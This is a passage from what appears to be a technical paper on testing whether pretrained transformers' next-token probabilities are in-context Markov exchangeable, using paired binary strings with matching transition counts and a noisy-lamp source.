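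Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, define the property for transformers. They call a transformer *in-context exchangeable* if the law defined by its next-token probabilities is exchangeable. It is *in-context $k$-Markov exchangeable* if the sequence of overlapping blocks of $k$ symbols is Markov exchangeable under this law. If the first block is also certain to return infinitely often, the law is a mixture of chains of order $k$, by the Diaconis–Freedman theorem. For $k=1$ the next-token probability is then

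$$p(y\mid y_{1:n})=\int Q_{y_n,\,y}\;\Pi(dQ\mid y_{1:n}),$$

where $Q$ is the latent transition table and $\Pi(\cdot\mid y_{1:n})$ is the posterior over such tables. Baker and colleagues work with small transformers trained on sources that have this property. For a pretrained model, someone would have to test it.

The test could use the pair 00101 and 01001, which have the same first symbol and transition counts:

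1. Choose a transition table, generate a context of about 100 symbols from it, and tell the model that each symbol depends only on the one before.
2. Append 00101 to the context and multiply the model's probabilities for the five symbols. Do the same with 01001. A Markov exchangeable model gives equal products.
3. Repeat this with 00011, which has the same number of 0s and 1s but different transitions. If the table repeats each symbol with probability 0.9, then 00011 is 81 times as probable as either of the other two, given the first 0. A model that gives all three strings the same probability passes the second step only because it ignores order.
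4. Replace the chain with the lamp's reports. A perfect predictor of the lamp must, in general, give the two strings different probabilities. When the reports are right with probability 0.9 and there is no context, 00101 is 1.27 times as probable as 01001.

The fourth step separates models that adapt to the source from models that treat every source in the same way:

| Behaviour of the model | Chain: 00101 and 01001 | Lamp: 00101 and 01001 |
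|---|---|---|
| adapts to the source | equal | unequal |
| always counts transitions | equal | equal |
| always gives recent symbols more weight | unequal | unequal |

Longer pairs would make the test more demanding. Shuffling all but the last entry in each row of a string's successor array, then reading off the new string, gives the second member of a pair. Each symbol should be a single token, and arbitrary words could replace the digits in case the model has learned patterns specific to strings of 0s and 1s. Falck and colleagues tried this with "tiger" and "hedgehog" in their coin experiment and saw no important difference.

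The test uses the model's probabilities directly, so it has no sampling noise from generated continuations. A trained network will still never give exactly equal products, so the size of the difference matters. A ratio of 1.1 between the two strings is 0.14 bits, while the ratio of 81 in the third step is 6.3 bits. Chlon and colleagues' formula can also measure how much the difference worsens prediction, if the average is taken over all strings with the same first symbol and transition counts instead of over all orders of the examples.

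Equal products would support a latent transition table only if the model's own continuations keep returning to the starting symbol. In the coin experiment, continuations from Llama 2 and Mistral drifted towards 1, and a model that does this might stop producing 0s. Generating several thousand symbols would reveal an early failure to return but could not show that the returns continue forever.

If a model fails on this pair, the same procedure with 000100 and 001000 tests order two. If a model failed the first test and passed the second, its latent would be a table with one row for each pair of symbols.
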